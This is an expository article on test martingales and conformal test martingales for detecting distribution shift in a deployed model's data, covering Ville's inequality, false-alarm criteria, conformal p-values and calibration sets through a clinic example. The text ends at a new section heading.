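# Test martingales for monitoring whether a deployed model's data still match its training assumptions

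## What is being tested, and why does an ordinary test fail on an endless stream?

A test martingale is the running wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a statistical hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has little chance of ever becoming rich, so a large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false. When a test martingale is used to monitor a deployed machine-learning model, the hypothesis is that the data the model now receives still behave like the data its developers used to train and check it. The best-known version for monitoring, the conformal test martingale, bets on the ranks of the model's prediction errors and does not require specifying the data's distribution.

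Suppose a clinic uses a model to estimate the probability that a patient has influenza from the patient's age, temperature and symptoms. The developers fitted the model to past records. They then calibrated it on further records, adjusting its output so that, for example, about one in five patients with an estimate of 20% had influenza. Now patients arrive one at a time. The model gives each patient a probability immediately, but the clinic can't compute the error until the laboratory result arrives days later. The clinic wants to detect a change in the data soon after it happens, but it can't know in advance when a change might happen or what it would look like.

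Late labels only delay the evidence, as long as the monitor processes patients in the order they arrived. If it processes results in the order the laboratory returns them, and positive results come back faster, then positives cluster at the start of the sequence even when nothing has changed.

### IID data, exchangeable data and shifts

Most guarantees for prediction algorithms assume that the observations are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that one distribution generates every observation and no observation depends on the others. *Testing Randomness Online* (Vovk, 2021) recommends checking this assumption throughout deployment and retraining the model once the assumption fails.

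Conformal test martingales test whether observations are exchangeable, which is a slightly weaker assumption than IID. Observations are exchangeable if no reordering changes their joint distribution, so the patients A, B, C are as probable in that order as in the order C, A, B. IID observations are always exchangeable because their joint probability is a product, which doesn't depend on the order of its factors.

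An exchangeable sequence need not be IID. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild technical conditions, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID sequences, meaning that it behaves as if a distribution had been picked at random and all the observations then drawn from it independently. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag containing one fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, then tosses it forever. The tosses are exchangeable but not IID, because a run of early heads makes further heads more probable. But an onlooker who sees only this one sequence sees IID tosses of one coin and cannot tell that it came from a bag.

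If a monitor raises a false alarm with probability at most 1% under every IID distribution, the same cap holds under every mixture of them, because an average of numbers that are at most 1% is also at most 1%. On an endless stream, the cap therefore covers all exchangeable data. Vovk (2020) states the corresponding fact for martingales in *Testing randomness*, the preprint of the same paper. A process that is a martingale under every IID distribution is also one under every exchangeable distribution.

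A finite sequence can be exchangeable without being IID. Vovk gives an example with an even number N of measurements, replacing each with 1 if it is at least as large as the median of the others and with 0 if it is smaller. If the measurements are IID and have no ties, the new sequence always has exactly N/2 ones in random order, so it is exchangeable. Under an IID distribution of zeros and ones, an exact half-and-half split has a probability of at most about 8% when N is 100 and 0.8% when N is 10,000. The exact balance could therefore lead a test of the IID assumption, but not a test of exchangeability, to reject the sequence. This difference matters little for monitoring, because a change over time shows up in the order of the data.

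The starting point of the sequence does matter. Suppose the clinic bought new thermometers the day before the model went live. Every patient since then comes from the same new distribution, so the order of the live records can't reveal the change. To detect it, the clinic has to start the sequence with the calibration records, so that the change falls within the data being tested. By the same logic, a model that was poor from the start and stays equally poor gives no reason for an alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) makes this explicit for a monitor of probability forecasts. Its null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, covers both well-calibrated models and models whose miscalibration is stable.

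A distribution shift is a change in the distribution that generates the data, after training or during deployment. Vovk (2020) notes in *Testing for concept shift online* that the literature often subdivides such shifts. Here x denotes a patient's record and y the laboratory result.

- Covariate shift: a care home opens nearby and the clinic sees older patients, though a patient with a given record is as likely to have influenza as before. The distribution of x changes, and that of y given x stays the same.
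- Label shift: in winter the share of patients with influenza rises from 5% to 20%, while those who have it show the same symptoms as in summer. The distribution of y changes, and that of x given y stays the same.
- Concept shift: the laboratory adopts a more sensitive assay and reports more positives among patients with identical records. The distribution of y given x changes.

The categories overlap. In winter a fever becomes a stronger sign of influenza, so the label shift also changes the distribution of y given x. Any of these changes breaks the exchangeability of the records if it happens partway through the sequence. It may also affect the model's errors, depending on the model and on how the monitor measures error.

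### The trouble with testing every day

The clinic could first try an ordinary significance test. Each evening it compares the day's prediction errors with those from calibration and raises an alarm if the p-value (the probability of a discrepancy at least this large when nothing has changed) falls below 0.05. The risk of a false alarm on any one evening is 5%.

Suppose that nothing changes for thirty days and that the thirty tests are independent. The probability that none of them gives an alarm is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, so the probability of at least one false alarm is about 79%. Over a year a false alarm is practically certain, and the clinic should expect about eighteen of them. Farran describes this as the basic trap in monitoring deployed models, and more refined tools can have the same problem. ADWIN, a drift detector that adapts the length of its comparison window, bounds the probability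 of a false alarm within a single window, but Farran points out that the bound does not extend to a stream in which the number of implicit tests keeps growing.

The clinic could instead pool all the data so far and repeat the test on the growing total. Successive tests then share data and tend to agree, so the error rate grows more slowly. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published the classical figures for clinical trials in 1969. The table compares such figures, taken from *Sequential Analysis* and *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, with the simple calculation for independent tests.

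| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of a false alarm, independent tests | Chance of a false alarm, accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 53.0% |

The right-hand column climbs slowly towards 100%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a standardised sum of unchanged data eventually goes beyond any fixed bound, so someone who keeps testing is certain to get a "significant" result eventually. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) note in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

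Trial statisticians deal with repeated testing by lowering the threshold for each test. For ten tests on accumulating data, a threshold of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, according to a table McPherson published in 1974 and discussed in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025). This correction requires the number of tests to be planned in advance, but monitoring a deployed model has no planned end.

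One can still spread the 5% over infinitely many days, for example by giving day k the threshold 0.05/(k(k + 1)), because these thresholds add up to 0.05. This procedure is valid but weak. On day 365 the p-value has to fall below about 0.0000004, and if each test uses only that day's data, a small but persistent change is unlikely to produce one that small. The clinic needs a way to carry evidence from one day to the next without having to make the threshold stricter for each new test.

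### The gambler's wealth

A simpler hypothesis than exchangeability is that a coin is fair. The gambler starts with wealth W₀ = 1. Before each toss she chooses a bet, which assigns a nonnegative payoff to each outcome so that the average payoff is 1 if the coin is fair. The payoff for the observed outcome then multiplies her wealth. One permitted bet pays 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, so after three heads and a tail she holds 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or about 1.69.

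A filtration is the growing record of what the bettor knows, where Fₙ is the information available after n observations. Her bet on observation n may depend only on Fₙ₋₁. A stopping time is a rule for quitting that needs no knowledge of the future. "Stop when the wealth first reaches 100" is a stopping time, but "stop at the highest wealth the game will ever bring" is not, because nobody can tell at the time that the wealth won't go higher.

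Since every bet averages 1, the expected next wealth equals the present wealth, whatever has happened so far:

E[Wₙ | Fₙ₋₁] = Wₙ₋₁.

A process with this property is a martingale. If the equality weakens to "at most", as when the house takes a cut of each bet, the process is a supermartingale. A test martingale or test supermartingale also starts at 1 and never becomes negative. As Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2011) explain in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, this means that the gambler in the betting story never risks more than the dollar she started with.

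The gambler's average wealth can stay at 1 even if she loses steadily on almost every path. With a fair coin, the bet above multiplies her wealth by a typical factor of √(1.5 × 0.5), about 0.87, per toss, while a few very lucky paths keep the average at 1. If the coin instead lands heads three times in four, the same bet increases her wealth by about 14% per toss in the long run, and she reaches 100 after roughly 35 tosses. No other fixed bet grows her wealth faster against that coin, because 1.5 and 0.5 are the ratios of the true probabilities (0.75 and 0.25) to the hypothetical ones (0.5 and 0.5).

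Exchangeability is harder to bet against than the fairness of a coin, because it covers a vast family of distributions and the bets must be fair under all of them. In some problems, no useful process meets this requirement. Ramdas and colleagues describe two solutions. The first is to hide part of the data from the gambler. Conformal test martingales do this by showing her only the conformal p-value, a randomised rank for each new error. The second is to have her play a separate game against every distribution in the family and report only her smallest wealth. Whichever distribution in the family is true, the game against it is fair, and the reported figure never exceeds her wealth in that game.

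The smallest wealth across the games need not be a supermartingale, but it is nonnegative, and its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. A process with these properties is called an e-process. Every test supermartingale is also an e-process, because quitting early cannot make a fair or unfavourable game profitable on average.

### Ville's inequality

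The cap on false alarms comes from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. If W is a test supermartingale under the null hypothesis, then for every c ≥ 1

P(W ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

The proof lets the gambler go home when she reaches her target. Let τ be the first time at which Wₙ ≥ c, with τ = ∞ if that never happens, and let Vₙ be the wealth of a gambler who plays as before up to time τ and then stops betting. Whether she is still playing at toss n depends only on the first n − 1 observations, so V makes either the same bet as W or no bet at all. It is again a test supermartingale, and its expected value at every time n is at most 1. On the paths where she has quit by time n, Vₙ is at least c; on all the others it is at least 0. Hence

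1 ≥ E[Vₙ] ≥ c · P(τ ≤ n),

and therefore P(τ ≤ n) ≤ 1/c. The right-hand side doesn't contain n. Letting n grow without limit gives P(τ < ∞) ≤ 1/c, which is the claim. The argument uses nothing beyond the expected value of the wealth at a stopping time, so the inequality holds for e-processes as well.

With c = 100, the clinic raises an alarm when the wealth first reaches 100. If nothing ever changes, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1%, no matter how many patients the clinic sees. With a threshold of 20, the limit is 5%, which was the nightly test's risk of a false alarm on its first evening alone. Both limits hold however often the clinic checks the wealth.

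The bound is also fairly tight. In the coin game, a single toss multiplies wealth by at most 1.5, so wealth that crosses 100 lands between 100 and 150. This overshoot is the only slack in the proof, because on paths that never cross, the wealth goes to zero if the coin is fair. The true probability of a false alarm therefore lies between 1/150 and 1/100. Ramdas and colleagues also consider overshoot a second-order matter in practice.

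An experiment by Vovk illustrates the guarantee on real data. He ran a conformal test martingale through the 9,298 images of USPS, a standard dataset of handwritten digits whose makeup changes along the sequence. The wealth rose from 1 to about 4.7 × 10¹⁸. He then shuffled the images at random, which makes any dataset exchangeable, and ran the same martingale again. This time the wealth ended at 0.0142. He judged from the original run that a digit classifier would clearly have needed retraining after about the 2,400th image. However, the wealth curve measures departure from exchangeability, and he did not report there how retraining would have affected accuracy.

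Wealth can also fall after a peak, which may make the null hypothesis look plausible again. The guarantee concerns the first crossing, so the probability of a false alarm at a threshold of 100 is still at most 1%, even if the wealth then drops to 2. Reporting only the highest wealth so far exaggerates the evidence, but Shafer and colleagues show that the exaggeration is limited, because one divided by the highest wealth is still a valid p-value whenever it is read.

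### Two ways to count false alarms

Ville's inequality caps the probability of false alarm (PFA). *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) defines the PFA as P(τ < ∞) when no change ever occurs, where τ is now the time of the alarm under any rule. Industrial quality control traditionally uses the average run length (ARL) instead, which is the expected value of τ when no change ever occurs. An ARL of 10,000 means that an unchanged stream runs for 10,000 observations on average before a false alarm.

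No rule can have both a PFA below 1 and a finite ARL. If the PFA is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the alarm never comes and τ is infinite, which makes its average, the ARL, infinite too. Conversely, if the ARL is finite, τ is finite with probability 1, so even a monitor with an ARL of ten billion is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

An ARL is also only an average, so a rule with a high ARL can still have a high probability of an early false alarm. Suppose a rule gives a false alarm on the first observation with probability one half and otherwise on observation 19,999. Its ARL is 10,000, yet half of its users get a false alarm immediately. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) calls this pattern "front-loaded false alarms". Bhattacharyya and Ramdas exclude it for their own detectors by requiring that, with a guaranteed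 ARL of γ, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations be at most m/γ. At γ = 10,000, this limits the probability of a false alarm on the first observation to 1 in 10,000, compared with one half for the rule above.

The same paper treats PFA as the right criterion where a false alarm has very serious consequences, and ARL as the standard one where occasional false alarms are tolerable. PFA is the stronger guarantee, but it lengthens the detection delay, the number of observations between a shift and the alarm. If the coin in the earlier game is fair for its first 50 tosses and then becomes biased, the gambler has typically lost more than 99.9% of her money by then, and she needs about 90 biased tosses to reach 100 instead of 35. With an alarm rule that controls the ARL, she has to win back only a limited part of this loss.

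### From Ville to conformal monitors

Ville introduced martingales into probability theory in his 1939 thesis. According to Shafer and colleagues, he considered only nonnegative martingales and emphasized their meaning as bets. In the 1940s, Joseph Doob made martingales a general technical tool, and Abraham Wald and George Barnard invented sequential analysis, the statistics of experiments without a fixed sample size. Statisticians adopted the mathematics much faster than they adopted the idea of treating a gambler's wealth as evidence, which remained in use mainly in the algorithmic theory of randomness.

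*Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) first applied the idea to exchangeability. It constructed what Vovk and colleagues described as "betting schemes that never risk bankruptcy", which are fair whenever the data are exchangeable, and tried them on the same handwritten digits. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the betting view remained a small specialty in statistics until around 2017, when several general methods for hypotheses that cover many distributions appeared almost at once. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposed that anyone who trains a prediction algorithm should also set up a martingale to detect when it needs retraining.

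## How do prediction errors become evidence against exchangeability?

To run a conformal test martingale, the clinic computes a score for each observation, ranks it among all the scores so far, and multiplies the gambler's wealth by an amount that depends on the rank. The clinic has to choose only the function that computes the scores and the scheme for betting on the resulting p-values, which together define the conformal test martingale (Vovk, 2024, *An optimality property of the Bayes–Kelly algorithm*).

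The influenza model forecasts probabilities, so its absolute errors can't exceed 1. For an example with a wider range of errors, suppose the clinic also has a model that predicts each patient's temperature the next morning. An observation is the patient's record together with the morning reading. The score is the absolute error in degrees Celsius, so a prediction of 38.0 and a reading of 38.2 give a score of 0.2. The first five patients have errors of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. Then the nurses start using a thermometer that reads about a degree too high, and the next four errors are 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2.

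The remaining steps use only each patient's score, so they couldn't detect that patients had become ten years older if the errors kept the same distribution. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) states more generally that, for independent observations, no conformal test martingale can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of its score unchanged.

### From an error to a p-value

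When observation n arrives, the clinic computes its conformal p-value:

pₙ = (number of scores below the new one + θₙ × number of scores equal to it) / n.

Both counts run over all n scores, including the new one, so the second is at least 1. The clinic's computer draws a new random number θₙ for each patient, uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the data.

The fourth patient's error is 0.4. Two of the four errors so far (0.2 and 0.1) are smaller, and only the new error equals 0.4. The p-value is therefore (2 + θ₄)/4, which is between 0.5 and 0.75. The worked example fixes every θ at 0.5 for display only, which gives a p-value of 0.625.

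An unusually large error gives a p-value near 1, the reverse of the convention in ordinary significance tests. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) counts the scores above the new one instead, so a strange observation gets a small p-value. Replacing p with 1 − p converts between the two conventions.

The random number θₙ breaks ties and fills the gaps between ranks. Vovk shows that for a given set of data, θₙ spreads pₙ evenly over an interval of length 1/n, or longer if other scores equal the new one. The first patient's p-value is θ₁, because there are no earlier errors to rank it against. By the thousandth patient, θ can move the p-value by at most 0.001 unless there are ties.

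### Why the p-values are independent

If the observations are exchangeable, the conformal p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Betting on Moments* (2026) calls this the fundamental theorem of conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the independence to a 2002 paper by Vovk and describe it as surprising, because the clinic reuses the same errors. The second patient's error of 0.5, for example, belongs to the reference set of every later patient. One might therefore expect a very large early error to push all the later ranks down together.

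Under exchangeability, errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are equally likely to arrive in any of their six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Errors below the second when it arrives | Errors below the third when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Every combination of the two counts occurs exactly once. If the second error is larger than the first, the third is still equally likely to be the smallest, middle or largest of the three, because the second error's rank depends only on how the first two compare, which has no bearing on which of the three errors came last.

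The general proof supposes that, for any given n, we know the first n scores as an unordered collection and all later scores in order. Under exchangeability, the nth score is equally likely to be any member of the collection. If all the scores differ, the number of scores below it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. Adding θₙ and dividing by n spreads each 1/n probability evenly over an interval of length 1/n. These n intervals exactly fill the range from 0 to 1, so pₙ is uniform.

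pₙ is still uniformly distributed when scores tie. Suppose m of the n scores share a value and k scores lie below it. The new score is one of the m with probability m/n, and in that case pₙ is spread evenly over the interval from k/n to (k + m)/n. The interval's length is also m/n, so pₙ falls in it with the same probability as a uniform variable would.

The later p-values don't depend on the order of the first n scores, because the clinic ranks each new score against all the earlier ones, whatever order they came in. The revealed information and the later random numbers therefore determine pₙ₊₁ and every p-value after it. Since pₙ is uniform even given all that information, it is uniform whatever the later p-values are.

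We can now work backwards from the last observation. With five patients, p₅ is uniform, p₄ is uniform given p₅, p₃ is uniform given p₄ and p₅, and so on down to p₁. The joint distribution is then the product of five uniform distributions, so the p-values are independent. The same steps work for any number of patients, and so for an endless stream.

The argument also covers scores that change as data arrive. Fedorova and colleagues recalculate the score of every image in their digit dataset whenever a new image arrives. An image's score is its distance to the nearest image with the same label, divided by its distance to the nearest image with a different label. For such scores, the proof conditions on the unordered observations instead of the unordered scores. It requires the score function to be symmetric, meaning an observation's score may depend on the other observations but not on their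 order.

Each new score must join the reference set. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if the clinic ranks every new error against the same fixed set, the p-values become dependent, because a set that happens to contain small errors makes all the later p-values too high.

### From p-values to wealth

The gambler bets that the p-values are not independent and uniform. A betting martingale F is a rule that assigns a nonnegative wealth to every finite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. The wealth is 1 before the first number, and averaging over the next number leaves it unchanged:

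∫₀¹ F(p₁, …, pₙ₋₁, u) du = F(p₁, …, pₙ₋₁).

A conformal test martingale is the wealth that results when the numbers are conformal p-values. The usual way to construct F is to choose a betting function fₙ before each step. It works like a bet in the coin game, except that the payoff depends on the p-value and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1:

Wₙ = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × fₙ(pₙ).

The gambler may choose fₙ in the light of p₁, …, pₙ₋₁. Once she has done so, Wₙ₋₁ and fₙ are both fixed, and pₙ is the only unknown. If nothing has changed, pₙ is uniform whatever the earlier p-values were, so its expected payoff is the integral of fₙ:

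E[Wₙ | p₁, …, pₙ₋₁] = Wₙ₋₁ × ∫₀¹ fₙ(u) du = Wₙ₋₁.

This makes the wealth a test martingale, so Ville's inequality applies. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) gives essentially the same derivation.

The gambler may see only the p-values, because pₙ is independent of the earlier p-values but not of the earlier errors. If she knew that the first patient's error was only 0.01 degrees, she would expect the second to probably be larger. She could then bet on a high p₂ with an advantage, and the game would no longer be fair.

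Vovk and colleagues use bets of the form 1 + ε(p − 0.5) in *Retrain or not retrain*. Setting ε = 1 bets that errors are growing and multiplies the wealth by 0.5 + p, a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The table applies this bet to the nine patients.

| Patient | Error | Errors below it | p-value (θ = 0.5) | Payoff 0.5 + p | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 1.25 |
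| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.94 |
| 6 (faulty thermometer) | 0.9 | 5 | 0.917 | 1.417 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 6 | 0.929 | 1.429 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.688 | 1.188 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.944 | 1.444 | 3.25 |

The wealth rises with each of the last four patients but ends near 3.3, far below an alarm level of 20. Someone looking at the raw errors would already suspect the thermometer. But each payoff is at most 1.5, so four of them can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most about 5.1, whether the thermometer is wrong by one degree or by thirty. If every further patient set a new record, the wealth would pass 20 with the fifth.

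The wealth also grows slowly because errors from the faulty thermometer enter the reference set. Patient 8's error of 0.8 is well above 0.5, the largest error before the fault, yet its p-value is only about 0.69 because the reference set already contains two errors from the faulty thermometer, 0.9 and 1.1, which make 0.8 look fairly ordinary. This contamination can eventually stop the wealth from growing.

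The evidence comes entirely from the order of the errors. If the same nine errors arrive in reverse order, the wealth ends at about 0.11. Averaged over all 362,880 possible orders, the final wealth is exactly 1, as it must be in a fair game. Ascending order is the most favourable for this bet, and it would bring the wealth to only about 13.5.

With real random numbers, the final wealth could be anywhere between about 0.64 and 10.9, depending on the nine values of θ. Its average over all possible draws is the 3.25 in the table, because the payoff is linear in p. Nine patients are an extreme case, since θ matters less as the reference set grows. The clinic still has to draw each number once and keep it, because the cap on false alarms would no longer hold if it reran the monitor with new numbers until it liked the result.

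The clinic also cannot fix θ at 0.5 and then use any bet it likes. The first p-value would always be 0.5, so a bet that pays 2 between 0.25 and 0.75 and nothing elsewhere would be certain to double the gambler's money. The straight-line bet is still safe when the scores are distinct, because its average payoff remains 1 with θ fixed at 0.5.

### Betting without random numbers

Some users may not want a monitor that gives different results on the same data. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a version that needs no random numbers. When the clinic counts from below, their version amounts to setting every θ to 0:

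pₙ = (number of scores below the new one) / n.

This p-value is conservative, because it is never larger than the randomised one and so tends to understate how unusual a large error is. If the scores are distinct and nothing has changed, it takes the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n with equal probability, so its mean is slightly below 0.5.

Now suppose that the payoff fₙ never decreases as p increases. Between k/n and (k + 1)/n, the function is at least as large as at the left end of the interval, which is the only point in the interval that the new p-value can take. The expected payoff is therefore at most the integral:

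E[fₙ(pₙ)] = (1/n) × [fₙ(0) + fₙ(1/n) + … + fₙ((n − 1)/n)] ≤ ∫₀¹ fₙ(u) du ≤ 1.

By the same backward argument, the p-values are still independent, so the wealth stays level or falls on average, whatever the earlier p-values were. Such a process is a conformal test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality still applies to it.

The theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues requires exchangeable observations, a symmetric score function, and scores that are distinct with probability 1 at every step. The bets must be nonnegative and average at most 1. They must also be nonincreasing, because Angelopoulos and colleagues count ranks from above; a clinic that counts from below needs nondecreasing bets. Their example is the bet (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2), with λ between 0 and 1. For λ = 2/3, and counted from below, this is the table's bet, 0.5 + p.

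The condition on the direction of the bets is necessary. With θ = 0 the first p-value is always 0, so a bet that pays 2 below 0.5 and nothing above would double the gambler's money on the first round whether or not the data are exchangeable. To bet that errors are shrinking, she has to set θ to 1. A bet that pays more than 1 at both ends of the range is unfair with either setting, so it needs the random numbers.

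Requiring distinct scores is also restrictive, because many natural scores have ties. Suppose θ = 0 and a classifier's score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The second p-value is 1/2 only if the first two scores were 0 and then 1, and the third p-value is then either 0 or 1/3. The third p-value can be 2/3 only if the first two scores were both 0, which makes the second p-value 0. The p-values are therefore dependent.

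This can make a bet favourable. Suppose the classifier is wrong 90% of the time, with independent errors, and the third bet pays 1.5 if p is at least 1/3 and nothing otherwise. The bet would pay 1 on average if p were uniform on [0, 1]. But after a second p-value of 1/2, it pays 1.5 with probability 0.9, or 1.35 on average, so the wealth isn't a supermartingale.

The cap on false alarms still holds despite such ties if the gambler fixes all her bets in advance and none of them decreases as p increases. A second gambler who makes the same bets on the same data but uses random θs would never have lower p-values than the first, so her wealth would never be lower either. The first gambler can therefore reach 100 only if the second does too, and the second has at most a 1% chance of doing so.

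Setting θ to 0 instead of 0.5 reduces the test's power. In the worked example, it lowers the final wealth from 3.25 to 0.64, and the gambler loses half her wealth on the first patient. For the bet 0.5 + p, the average payoff on patient n is 1 − 1/(2n) when nothing has changed, so her expected wealth after 1,000 patients is about 0.018 instead of 1. Most of that loss comes early, while the reference set is small. If she watches the first 1,000 patients without betting, the next 1,000 reduce her expected wealth by only about 29%.

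### Why the first errors must come from held-out data

The clinic can't fill the reference set with the model's errors on its training records. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a model is likely to overfit its training data, which makes its errors there smaller than its errors on new observations from the same distribution. New errors would then rank too high even if the distribution had not changed.

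In the extreme case, a model has memorised 1,000 training records and has an error of zero on each. Every new patient has some positive error, so the next p-values are all close to 1. If a gambler starts betting at the first new patient, using the bet 0.5 + p, their capital passes 20 times its starting value at the eighth. This doesn't contradict Ville's inequality, because the sequence of errors was never exchangeable.

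The standard remedy is to hold out a calibration set, a batch of records that the developers don't use for training. They fit the model on the other records and then leave it unchanged. The clinic puts the calibration errors at the start of the sequence and adds the error for each live patient as it arrives. Because the model was trained on neither group, the errors from both are exchangeable if the data haven't changed.

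The developers of the influenza model used further records to adjust its probabilities. Errors on those records may be slightly too small as well, because the adjustment was a kind of fitting. Strictly, the monitor needs a batch of records that was used for neither training nor adjustment.

The training records can come from a different population. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the calibration records and the new observations only need to be exchangeable with one another given the training data. A clinic could therefore take a model from a hospital abroad and monitor it validly with its own calibration records. The monitor would compare live patients with the clinic's calibration patients, so the difference between the two countries would not cause an alarm. That difference could cause one if the calibration records came from the hospital abroad.

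Holding records out leaves fewer for training. The clinic could instead refit the model on all the data, including the newest observation, whenever a patient arrives. The errors are then comparable as long as the fitting procedure ignores the order of the data, but the clinic has to compute a new fit for every patient.

Vovk and colleagues reduce the waste in another way. They divided 3,299 white wines into three nearly equal parts and trained a model to predict wine quality three times, each time holding out a different part for calibration. This gave three martingales, each of which ran through about 1,100 calibration wines and then 1,599 test wines. When the model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the test wines were red, all three martingales reached values of around 10⁷⁰. When the test wines were white, their values fell. If the user raises an alarm as soon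 as any of the three reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 3%, because each martingale contributes at most 1%.

A larger calibration set also makes the ranks more precise. Suppose the clinic had started with 100 calibration errors below 0.6 instead of five, and had begun betting only with the first patient measured by the faulty thermometer. The error of 0.8 would then have had a p-value of about 0.98 instead of 0.69, because two contaminating errors barely change a rank among a hundred. After the four patients, the wealth would have been about 4.9, close to this bet's maximum of 5.1.

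## Why does the monitor look only at ranks, and are there other ways to test exchangeability?

If a gambler sees the errors themselves and her wealth has to be a supermartingale under every IID distribution, she can't make any money, with or without a shift. This is true even though the errors contain more information than their ranks, which show whether a new error is larger than most of the earlier ones but not by how much.

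### Why a gambler who sees the raw data can't win

Suppose the clinic turns the influenza model's probabilities into yes-or-no diagnoses and records a 1 for each wrong diagnosis and a 0 for each right one. The null hypothesis is that these records are IID with some unknown error rate p. After 1,000 patients and 100 errors, the gambler suspects that the error rate is rising. She looks for a bet that multiplies her wealth by a if the next diagnosis is wrong and by b if it is right. Her expected wealth must not rise under any error rate, so

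pa + (1 − p)b ≤ 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Letting p approach 1 gives a ≤ 1, and letting it approach 0 gives b ≤ 1. Neither outcome can make her richer.

The supermartingale condition applies after every history that could occur. It must therefore hold for an error rate of 99% even when only a tenth of the diagnoses so far were wrong, because that rate could produce such a record, though with a tiny probability. Vovk (2023), in *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing*, gives the same explanation. The IID hypothesis puts no restriction on the distribution of the next observation, so the gambler's capital can only go down.

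Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, derive the result from a property called fork-convexity. Take two distributions Q and Q′ over whole sequences. Draw the first s observations from Q, then toss a coin to decide whether to carry on with Q or switch to Q′. The coin's bias may depend on the observations so far. For data with finitely many possible values, this gives the first t observations, with t > s, the probability

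h · Q(x₁, …, xₜ) + (1 − h) · Q(x₁, …, xₛ) · Q′(x₁, …, xₜ) / Q′(x₁, …, xₛ),

where h is the probability of staying with Q. (If the first s observations are impossible under Q′, h must be 1.) The result is a fork-convex combination of Q and Q′. An ordinary mixture, such as the bag of coins, is the special case s = 0, in which the only choice comes before the first observation.

If the gambler's wealth is a supermartingale under both Q and Q′, it is also one under every fork-convex combination of them, because the condition applies to one observation at a time. The next observation follows Q up to the fork and either Q or Q′ afterwards, so her expected wealth never rises. A jump in the error rate from 10% to 40% after patient 5,000 is such a fork, with s = 5,000 and h = 0, so a gambler whose bets are fair at both rates gains no advantage from the jump.

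Forking again after every observation can produce, or approximate arbitrarily closely, any distribution over sequences of zeros and ones, including one that produces a given sequence with certainty. Under that distribution, the bettor's expected wealth is her actual wealth on the sequence, so her actual wealth can't rise. Ramdas and colleagues conclude that a test supermartingale of this kind never exceeds 1 on any sequence, and that the only test martingale is the one that stays at 1.

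Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a related theorem for data of any kind. It assumes that the observations are independent and that the gambler's wealth is nonnegative, starts at 1 or less and depends only on the raw data. The wealth must also be a supermartingale whenever the data are IID from any distribution in some convex class, which is a class that includes every mixture of its members. The class must contain both P₀, the distribution before the shift, and P₁, the distribution after it. The wealth is then also a supermartingale when the data shift from P₀ to P₁ at any fixed time. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an alarm threshold of 100, however large the shift is.

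A mixture that draws each patient from P₁ with probability 99% and from P₀ with probability 1% shows why convexity matters. Any run of patients from P₀ could also have come from this mixture, so the next bet must be fair under it. The bet's average payoff under P₁ is therefore at most 1/0.99, since the payoff under P₀ can't be negative. As the share of P₁ in the mixture approaches 100%, this limit falls to 1.

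The theorem doesn't apply if the clinic knows P₀ exactly, because the null hypothesis then contains only one distribution. The gambler could win the coin game for the same reason, since she bet only against a fair coin. If she knew that the error rate was 10% and would jump to 40% after patient 5,000, she could start betting then and multiply her wealth by 4 for each wrong diagnosis and by 2/3 for each right one. Her wealth would typically reach 100 in about 15 patients.

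### Winning by forgetting

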